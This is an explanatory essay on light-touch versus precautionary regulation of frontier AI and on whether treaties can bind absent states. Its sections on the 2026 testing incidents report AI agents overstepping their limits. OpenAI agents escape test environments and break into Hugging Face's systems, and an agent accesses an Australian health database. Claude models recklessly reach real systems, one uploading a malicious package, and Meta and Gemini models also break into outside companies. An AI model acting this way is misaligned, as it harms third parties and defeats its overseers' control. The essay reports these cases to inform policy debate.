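# Light-Touch or Precautionary Regulation of Frontier AI, and Whether International Rules Can Bind States That Do Not Join

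## The dispute and its terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Governments disagree about how to regulate it. Under light-touch regulation, a state relies on existing law, voluntary commitments by companies and action after harm has happened, and imposes few duties before release. Under precautionary regulation, a state demands evidence of safety before a company trains or releases a system, even where the harm is uncertain. Governments also disagree about international rules, particularly whether they are worth having if some states never join and some firms evade them.

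Both disagreements surfaced at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026, when France, which held the presidency that month, convened a ministerial briefing on AI. It was the first Council meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

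### The Security Council meeting

The heads of two leading developers spoke to the Council as guests. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to it. Both asked states for common safeguards. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to check what models can do, and shared tests. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and quick reporting of incidents.

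Neither man thought that companies should settle the matter alone. Yet both their firms had released new models in the week since the two called for the industry to "pace the frontier", ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The releases could suggest insincerity, or that competing firms will not hold back without a rule that covers all of them. Altman denied that competition left OpenAI no choice, and said the company had slowed down unilaterally before. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, also disagreed that competition left companies no choice. He told ambassadors that the race was "the product of choices" by the companies, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

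Britain took the executives at their word, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a single set of global standards (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

China also backed shared governance, but its statement mostly concerned who makes the rules. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel, with more say for developing countries and a global framework that commands broad consensus. Fu also insisted that each country may choose its own AI technology, and attacked exclusive "small circles" that force others to pick sides. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports the statement at length. Fu called for better regulatory frameworks and emergency response, but said little about what a developer must show before releasing a model.

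The United States opposed both a pause in AI development and a new global structure to constrain it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI justified neither. But according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he told the other delegations that they should make laws for their own people, as Americans' representatives would for Americans.

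President Donald Trump had set that line the day before, in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that Trump rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI and refused to stifle a technology he expected to outgrow the industrial revolution. He added that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported that he also disparaged warnings about AI safety by comparing them to warnings about climate change. Trump proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve the term for AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

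Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the White House and its allies as isolated in their position. That seems right about the mood of the week but less clearly right about international control, since Russia also told the Council that controls on AI should be a national decision. Isolation in a debate also does little harm to a government whose own companies build much of the technology in question. Calls for joint rules continued, and in November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, returned to the Council to ask for common baselines and independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

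### Who builds frontier AI, and whom it affects

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, analysing documents or answering scientific questions. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model that counts as frontier AI this year may be ordinary the next, so anyone drafting a rule has to say which models it covers. One common proxy is compute, the processing power a developer uses to train a model.

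Compute is also the main reason so few companies build frontier AI. Training it takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can pay for. Most of those companies are in the United States and China, which BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report, described as the two dominant players in AI development. An agreement between those two governments alone would cover most frontier developers, but if either refused to join, it would leave a very large gap however many other states took part.

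Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the models. Few organisations can build such a model from scratch, but many can use one, and a government cannot recall the copies.

Frontier AI affects people far beyond the countries where it is built. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from their closed test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as Stanciuc reported it, the agents took about 17,600 actions over five days. That case shows a developer losing control of its agents. An incident that Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting better shows why other governments should have a say. An OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, and Australian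 voters have no influence over the American rules that apply to OpenAI. Bengio argued to the Council that no state can contain such dangers alone and that they cross borders, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Harm that crosses borders gives a state a reason to care about its neighbours' rules. Much of the argument is about the separate question of whether a treaty would improve those rules.

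### Strictness and level

The speakers in New York ran two questions together. The first is about strictness, or how much a developer must show before it may train or release a model. The second is about level, or whether each state decides for itself or states decide jointly, and whether they make promises or law. Any answer about strictness can go with any answer about level, though people often assume that strict rules are global and light rules are national.

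| | Each state makes its own rules | States make rules together |
|---|---|---|
| **Light-touch** | The White House | Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face |
| **Precautionary** | US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley | Yoshua Bengio |

The White House and Bengio hold the familiar pairings. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI and for international agreements to go with it.

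Delangue, who runs the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, took an international but fairly light-touch position. He asked the Council for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents, perhaps including a duty to share full records of what an agent did. That duty would apply once something had gone wrong. He also wanted more open-source AI, did not want governments to hold back releases, and warned that fear should not drive decisions about the technology.

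No speaker fits the strict national cell cleanly. Russia's deputy representative came nearest, arguing that reducing the risks begins with human control over AI and that each state should decide on such controls nationally, but was vague about how strict they should be (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). A 2023 proposal by Blumenthal and Hawley is a better example, and it does not depend on a treaty. Under it, an independent American body would license the developers of advanced models, on conditions that included testing before deployment.

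Governments do not always stay in one cell. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that before Trump's speech, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said Washington and Beijing were discussing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By October the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents. So the American objection is to global governance, and it seems to leave room for small deals with a rival.

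The grid helps sort the arguments. The case for light rules rests on four claims: that treaties cannot bind outsiders, that states and firms evade rules, that restraint hands the lead to rivals, and that voluntary partnership between companies and government works better. The claim about outsiders, if true, is a reason to doubt treaties, but not a reason for a country to skip safety checks at home. The claim about rivals is mainly an argument against one country being strict alone. It can even support joint rules, because a restraint that every competitor shares gives none of them the lead. Evasion is a problem for binding rules both at home and internationally. A government could prefer voluntary partnership at home and still want a treaty on, say, biological weapons.

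### Binding rules, licences and parties

A rule is binding if breaking it violates the law. Declarations and pledges can carry political weight, but a government that ignores one breaks no law. Words such as "standards" and "safeguards" don't specify whether a rule is binding, which may be part of their appeal to diplomats. Britain's proposed standards, for example, would come from the G20, whose leaders issue declarations but do not legislate. The standards would bind nobody until states wrote them into a treaty or their own statutes.

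Licensing is a binding rule that bars a developer from training or releasing a covered model without government permission. Under a duty to publish test results or report accidents, by contrast, the developer still decides when to go ahead. Licensing also differs from voluntary testing before release, in which a company agrees to let government experts examine a model and can in principle stop.

The basic vocabulary for treaties comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. A party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Many treaties require ratification after signature, and a state that ratifies does not become a party until the treaty takes effect. Well over a hundred states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but it is still not in force, so it has no parties in the Convention's sense.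 A non-participating state is one that has not joined a given treaty. International lawyers call it a "third state", however many parties the treaty has.

Companies do not normally become parties to treaties. A treaty on frontier AI would put duties on the governments that joined, and each would then have to impose matching duties on companies through its own law. If the United States stayed out, OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing under the treaty at home, but they could still be subject to its rules in member countries where they do business.

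### Three kinds of evasion

People who doubt international rules often say that states will evade them. Evasion can mean three different failures, and all three have occurred under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Inspections cannot solve the problem of states that never join. The parties can only make joining more attractive, make staying out less attractive, or write the treaty so that it works without the absent state.

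**Joining and cheating.** A state can join a treaty and secretly break it, as Iraq did with a weapons programme that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. This is a breach of law, but it is hard to detect, so treaties depend on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A record of caught violations is ambiguous evidence, because it shows both that parties break rules and that inspectors detected these breaches.

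North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The treaty allows a party to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state that properly uses such a clause does not breach the treaty by leaving, and the other parties at least get a warning. But North Korea had already breached its inspection duties, so the same state can both violate a treaty and leave it.

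Evidence about one of these failures is little help in predicting the others. Trump's speech makes it likely that the United States will stay out of a global AI treaty, at least for now, but it is no reason to expect the treaty's parties to cheat. Finding that one party cheated would also not show that states outside the treaty will stay out.

Firms can avoid rules in ways similar to those open to states. A developer can place its work in a country with weaker rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage and resembles a state never joining a treaty. It can also stay and conceal a breach, which the regulator, like an inspector, then has to detect. Or it can break a promise. If the promise was a voluntary pledge, the company usually needs no withdrawal clause and may not have to give notice.

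## The case for light rules, rapid deployment and partnership with industry

American officials took a position to the United Nations in September 2026 that Vice President JD Vance had already set out at a Paris summit in February 2025. The summit was the third in a series of government meetings on AI that had begun in Britain in 2023 with safety as its theme. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. He argued that heavy regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off and would unfairly favour the firms already on top. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an approving commentary from a free-market think tank, quotes the speech at length. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Vance also said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

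The administration turned the speech into policy in July 2025 with America's AI Action Plan. *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints much of the plan with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The plan presents AI as a race whose winner will set the world's standards, and promises to free companies from "bureaucratic red tape". It criticizes the UN, the G7, the G20 and other bodies for too often pushing burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct, and says Chinese companies have influenced some of the work. Michael Depp, one of the CNAS commentators, saw little new in this. He noted that the United States had long doubted that UN bodies should write enforceable rules for AI, and had itself proposed some vague codes of conduct.

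"We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He described international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination. That leaves out the ordinary reason for signing a treaty. A state gives up some freedom of action because it expects something worth more in return, as the United States does whenever it signs a trade agreement.

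Kratsios also told developing countries that focusing on speculative risks would shut them out of the AI economy, and offered them finance and technical help to buy American systems. Many governments do seem to care more about access than safety. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

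### Pax Silica and "innovation sovereignty"

The administration has its own international programme. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. Signatories of the nonbinding *Pax Silica Declaration* say they will cooperate on investment security, infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology, but the declaration does not require them to test models or report accidents. Ten more partners, including the European Union, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other nations also signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which endorses "pro-innovation regulation" and an environment in which companies can "test, deploy, and scale" AI.

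A few days before the summit, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, set out the theory behind this approach in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He argued against the idea, which he attributed to the UN, that every country should own a minimum of its own computers, data and models. In his view, a company that copies an existing product enters a crowded market and sees its profits shrink towards nothing, while a company that makes something new has no competitors and keeps the gains. By the same reasoning, forty governments that each paid for a national champion would each end up with a small copy of last year's technology. Helberg wanted allies to specialise and trade instead, and to measure their sovereignty by what they can contribute to the next breakthrough, which he called "innovation sovereignty". His example was 5G, where American firms bought network equipment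 from allies and focused on the software and cloud services that run over it.

This is a reasonable argument against duplicating technology, but it has little bearing on who should check the technology for safety. A country that buys its models from American companies has, if anything, more reason to want a say in the rules those companies follow. Not all the signatories treat Pax Silica as a promise of light regulation, either. The EU joined (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026) and kept its AI Act, though it has postponed some of the Act's duties.

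At the same summit, Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, called for an end to "the myth of AI global governance" and said that companies, not governments, had built the frontier of technology (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Earlier that month, Helberg had told an audience at the Atlantic Council that the White House was highly sceptical of supranational bodies, but that officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*).

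### The evasion argument

American officials rarely lay out their reasoning against international limits step by step. Put in order, the four claims behind it run roughly like this:

1. International rules cannot bind states that stay out of them.
2. Some states and firms will evade whatever rules exist.
3. Restraint therefore falls on the careful and hands the lead to the rest.
4. Partnership between companies and government, together with fast deployment, gives more safety at less cost.

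The conclusion is that governments should keep their own rules light and not seek binding international limits. That conclusion requires each premise to establish more than first appears necessary.

Even if a treaty cannot legally bind states that do not join, it could still be useful unless the absent states are the ones that matter and only a legal duty would change what they do. For AI, the absent states could easily be the ones that matter. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

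It is harder to show that outsiders cannot be influenced, and American policy is based on the opposite assumption. Helberg has promised to "resist the extraterritorial reach" of burdensome foreign regulation (New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*), which he would have little need to do if foreign rules had no effect on American firms. The Action Plan also recommends tariffs and other penalties for allies that undercut American export controls, the national rules that ban sales of listed technology abroad or require a license for them. The premise is also somewhat circular when an American official uses it, because the United States is the most important likely absentee and could change that by joining.

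The second premise concerns evasion, which happens under every law. Evasion counts against having a rule at all only if it is so common or so serious that the rule makes people no safer. Dean Ball, a policy writer who went on to work in the White House science office, has given reasons on both sides. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that a state can monitor frontier developers fairly easily because there are only a few of them. But he also estimated that any given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, and so spreads to smaller developers whom a state can hardly monitor. If that is right, a rule for frontier developers could work perfectly and still delay the spread of a capability only for a limited time. That delay might be very valuable, depending on what people do with it.

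The third premise holds only if safety checks slow a careful developer so much that it loses the lead, its rivals do not slow down for reasons of their own, and the change of leader makes the world more dangerous. Formal models of races produce no single result on this. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), explains why even a short delay hurts the developer. A company recovers much of the cost of training a frontier model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so each week of waiting takes a noticeable share of its income. That commercial loss does not show that a review lasting a few weeks would lead a rival country to overtake the United States.

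The case for partnership rests on the fourth premise, that voluntary arrangements would do better than compulsory ones. An obvious objection is that a firm that would evade a law can also decline an invitation. The best reply is that partnership can work without restraining that firm. If a careful developer is ahead of the others, it can discover a dangerous capability first and tell the government, which gives defenders time to prepare before a less careful developer has it too. This works only if the careful firms stay ahead and share what they learn, and if the defenders can make use of the time.

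### Permissionless innovation

Free-market writers made a more general case for light rules well before frontier AI existed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute favors permissionless innovation as the default, so that people may create new things without prior approval and the law deals with particular abuses. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer accepted that precaution has a stronger claim where a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". If a harm must meet every test, this exception covers almost none of the disasters people fear from frontier AI, because nobody can show that they are highly probable. But it could cover many of them if a terrible enough harm can make up for a doubtful probability. Much of the disagreement with supporters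 of precaution is over which reading is right.

Permissionless innovation usually means regulating what people do with AI instead of the models themselves. Kratsios wanted to update existing frameworks with rules for each use and sector. A medical regulator would oversee diagnostic tools and a banking regulator would oversee automated lending, but neither would license the underlying general-purpose model. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball (2025) and Ketan Ramakrishnan describe the appeal for developers, who could experiment without licences or a mass of technical standards.

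Rules for models also have technical problems. A law that covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute gradually applies to smaller firms that may be unable to comply, as Ball points out in his proposal for private governance. It can also miss models that are plainly at the frontier. Several thresholds were set before "reasoning" models appeared and would not have covered them, since these models gain much of their ability from further training after the initial run. Developers now update their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to say when an approved model has become a new one.

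Ball nevertheless thinks that rules for uses are not enough, because only the developer can check its training data for security problems, build in controls, or hand a model to the government before release. He would regulate the company as a whole, including its internal systems and safety practices. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation, before there was any customer or use for a sector regulator to supervise.

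### Learning from deployment

In May 2026, Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, opposed a reported White House plan to approve AI models before release. Some officials wanted a process like the one for new medicines. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, replied that a drug has fixed chemical properties and risks that researchers can measure, while a language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and an almost unlimited range of inputs. He distinguished risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. He observed that even developers with full access to their own models cannot eliminate false answers, so a government certificate would provide at most "a false sense of security".

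Lyons would rather learn from experience which capabilities and design choices injure people. Companies would release their models, courts would make them pay for harms that occur, and industry standards would gradually develop from the cases. The Action Plan similarly calls for a "try-first" culture and for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can quickly deploy and test AI tools if they agree to share the results openly.

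The point about uncertainty is a good one, but it does not favour release, because if nobody can estimate how dangerous a model is, nobody can know that the danger is small. Lyons himself relies on developers' in-house tests to catch the worst problems. Learning from lawsuits also requires harms that a society can absorb and that a court can trace to a defendant. Bad medical advice from a chatbot might meet both conditions, but an engineered epidemic would not. The Action Plan is stricter about that risk. It would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

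### Large firms, state power and the nuclear example

Vance, Kratsios, Thierer and Lyons argue that strict rules protect the largest companies. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for firms of any size, so OpenAI can afford it more easily than a start-up can. Licensing also pushes firms towards similar products, leaving them fewer ways to compete. Lyons recalled that economists were less surprised than most people when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023.

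The strength of this objection depends on whom the rules cover. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Start-ups could not match that even if no licence were required, and the cost of testing is small by comparison. The objection is much stronger against broad rules, or against a fixed threshold that ordinary firms reach after a few years.

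Kratsios also warned that measures taken in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control". Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, described how that might happen in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). According to Loesel, China began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public generative AI services in 2023. Registration then turned into licensing, as regulators started to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on "core socialist values". Loesel argued that an American government that could block a company's revenue could extract concessions in the same way. It might first ask for proof that a model will not help to build cyberweapons, and some years later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

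This worry doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions at the start, which makes it one of the more persuasive arguments for light rules. China is an imperfect guide, since the state there controlled the media and the internet long before it registered algorithms. Governments can also pressure companies without a licensing law. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, Tanner and colleagues report. That month Ball argued, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that a supposedly voluntary testing order had become an involuntary licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would be less open to that kind of abuse than an informal understanding, so fear of arbitrary power can also be a reason for clear law.

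Nuclear power is the favourite historical example among advocates of light rules. Kratsios called it a foundation for a future of abundance that people had abandoned, and Thierer said that society had "precautionary-principled" it out of existence. The underlying argument is that people notice the accidents a technology causes but not the benefits they never received, such as cleaner air from replacing more coal plants with reactors. Regulators who answer only for accidents will therefore tend to be too cautious.

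That thought is sound, but regulation was only one of nuclear power's problems, and nuclear plants still generate nearly a fifth of American electricity. Regulation and poor management of construction both added to the cost of new plants, and cheap gas later made them harder to justify. Public fear also grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, so the lesson for a young industry could equally be to avoid an early disaster. Janet Egan, another of the CNAS commentators, made that point about AI when she warned that a large incident could destroy public trust and stall innovation. Kratsios himself named trust as one of the two main limits on the use of AI in America.

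### What partnership consists of

Supporters of light rules expect companies and government to work together on safety. The main American body for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made such agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The Action Plan assigned CAISI to evaluate national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Loesel favoured having developers share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, so that officials could identify threats and prepare a response. This would need no new law. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order with a broadly similar voluntary framework, which gives the government up to 30 days of access before release.

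Partners can also share information about threats. A company that discovers a new form of attack protects others only if it tells them. Competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, as Ball notes, so they need a government agency or private body as an intermediary. Trump's order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, which will help companies and operators of critical infrastructure find and patch flaws. When the Action Plan proposed such sharing, Morgan Peirce of CNAS thought it too passive and wanted companies and agencies to plan and rehearse their response to an attack together.

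Lyons' example of good practice is Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic found in its own tests that a new model, Mythos, could discover and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to a small group of firms, including Amazon and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences. No law required this. Lyons credited reputation and commercial interest, which he expects to make companies police themselves when the stakes are high. The project gave defenders the head start that the fourth premise depends on, but it was one decision by one company, and Anthropic no longer thinks such decisions are enough. By June 2026 it was calling for mandatory testing before release, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

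Companies would also write many of the technical standards. In New Delhi, the administration announced an initiative to develop "industry-led" standards for AI agents, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, as convener (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). The engineers who build agents know best how agents fail, but they work for firms that would have to pay to meet a demanding standard.

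### Private governance

Ball's proposal would give companies a firmer reason to take part. Under his scheme of private governance, the government would authorise private bodies to certify that frontier developers who choose to join meet a heightened standard of care. The law would then protect certified developers from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. Developers that stay out would remain under ordinary law. Ball wants several certifiers with different standards and methods because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough and thinks nobody yet knows which approach is best.

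California considered a version of this in 2025. State senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers, whose certification would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. That was broader than Ball's protection, which covers only misuse by customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear the loss. It also found the checks on independence weak, because the bill set no threshold for a certifier's independence from industry and certifiers would have audited themselves. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, where Ball was then a fellow, counted itself among the few bodies likely to qualify as certifiers.

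The main objection to any scheme of this kind is that developers choose and pay their certifier. The legal protection is worth the same whoever grants it, so a developer has an incentive to pick the least demanding one. A strict certifier loses clients until it relaxes its standards or closes. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar temptation before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for their ratings. Even *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, published by the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, urged lawmakers to be careful about who does the certifying.

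Defenders of private governance reply that the state controls entry to the market. A certifier that loses its authorisation loses all its clients at once, which should worry it more than losing one client by being strict. The original California bill allowed the attorney general to revoke a certifier's authorisation if a model it had certified caused significant harm, or if its independence from the industry was compromised. Certifiers could then compete on speed, cost and the quality of their methods, while the government set minimum standards.

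The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 keeps the certifiers but drops the legal shield. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of the new "independent verification organizations", and in a lawsuit an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A verifier may charge market rates, but its pay may not depend on its findings. Without the shield, developers gain less from lenient certification, but they also have less reason to take part at all. The pay rule solves only part of the original problem, because a verifier that gives an unwelcome verdict keeps its fee but may lose the next contract.

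Only a capable supervisor could catch a verifier that went easy on its clients, and Ball's case for private governance starts from doubts that the state is capable enough. Still, supervising a handful of verifiers is a smaller job than testing every model, and California has given its agency until the start of 2028 to write the criteria.

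## The case for safety checks before release

Lyons would let the courts deal with harm after a release. Supporters of precautionary regulation accept that approach for most products, but they think frontier AI could do harm that nobody could reverse and no developer could pay for.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, observe that governments have usually waited for a catastrophe before adapting to a new technology. The United States, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher doubt that waiting would work for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, because people may not be able to recover from a mistake with a system more intelligent than they are.

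### The precautionary principle

This position draws on a principle from environmental policy. Governments adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* at a UN conference in 1992. Under its Principle 15, a state facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

This is the weak form of the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. It does not specify what the state should do, and its condition that measures be cost-effective lets a government consider their cost. Lyons could accept it and still argue that voluntary testing is the most cost-effective measure.

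The strong form of the precautionary principle places the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity instead of the public. Scientists and environmental campaigners called for this in 1998 at a meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. For frontier AI, it would mean that a developer would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. The difference between the weak and strong forms matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for a new model. The weak form says a regulator may step in despite poor evidence, while the strong form bars release until the developer produces evidence that the model is safe.

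The White House came close to the strong form for a few weeks in 2026. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model that April, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". But the order Trump signed in June was voluntary, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

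Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle contradicts itself. Every option carries risks, he reasoned, so a rule against taking any unproven risk forbids both action and inaction. A regulator who delays a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Similarly, releasing an AI model that is good at finding security flaws may help attackers, but holding it back leaves hospitals running software that the model could have helped to repair. Sunstein thought that people overlook this because they notice some dangers much more readily than others.

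In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Cass Sunstein still argued that governments should take very large harms seriously even when they are unlikely, while counting the costs of precautions and the new risks they create. Where nobody can assign probabilities, he thought it could be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, provided this does not mean giving up too much. This is much more modest than the strong form of the precautionary principle. It gives governments a reason to review models that might cause a catastrophe, but not to demand proof of safety from every new chatbot.

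### When a review pays for itself

A simple inequality puts the costs of acting and of waiting side by side. A review before release is worthwhile when

q × d × L > C × t

Here q is the chance that a model has a catastrophic defect, d is the chance that the review catches the defect and prevents the harm, and L is the loss the defect would otherwise cause. C is what society loses in each month of delay, and t is the number of months.

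Suppose q is 0.1%, d is 0.5, L is $30 trillion (roughly a year of American economic output), C is $5 billion and t is 2. The review then saves an expected 0.001 × 0.5 × $30 trillion, or $15 billion, and costs $10 billion. If q is only 0.01%, the review saves $1.5 billion and still costs $10 billion, so society would do better without it. With the other numbers unchanged, the review breaks even when about one model in 1,500 has a defect.

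These numbers are illustrative. The two camps could probably agree on a rough range for the cost of delay, and few people deny that a catastrophe would be very expensive. The camps disagree mostly about q and d. Lyons, for example, expects a government certificate to give false security, which in effect means he thinks d is small.

Someone who thinks q is large and d is small will not be satisfied with a review either, and has a reason to want a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed one on the day of the Security Council meeting. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

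Even a small chance that q is high can justify a review, because it raises the average estimate. If an official thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is perfectly safe and a 10% chance that q is 1%, the official's overall estimate of q is 0.1%. That is high enough to justify the review, even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. This is the best answer to the complaint that nobody knows how dangerous the models are. But the official needs some reason for the 10%, since anyone can justify almost any precaution by inventing a small chance of disaster.

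The inequality also shows why a company might skip a review that society needs. Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion and loses $1 billion for each month it waits. Its owners can lose no more than the company is worth in a catastrophe, so the review saves them an expected $0.5 billion and costs them $2 billion. Society would gain $5 billion from the same review. A careful company might wait anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it would be acting against its owners' financial interest. This is the main economic argument for making the review compulsory.

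The inequality does not account for what other developers do during the delay. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the review prevents much less harm.

### The testing incidents of 2026

No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate q from past cases. Supporters of compulsory checks point instead to the summer of 2026, when models from several leading developers broke into real computer systems during tests. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was the first to become widely known.

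Anthropic then disclosed four incidents involving its Claude models, which it reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic partly blamed the configuration, but it also judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

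Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three companies.

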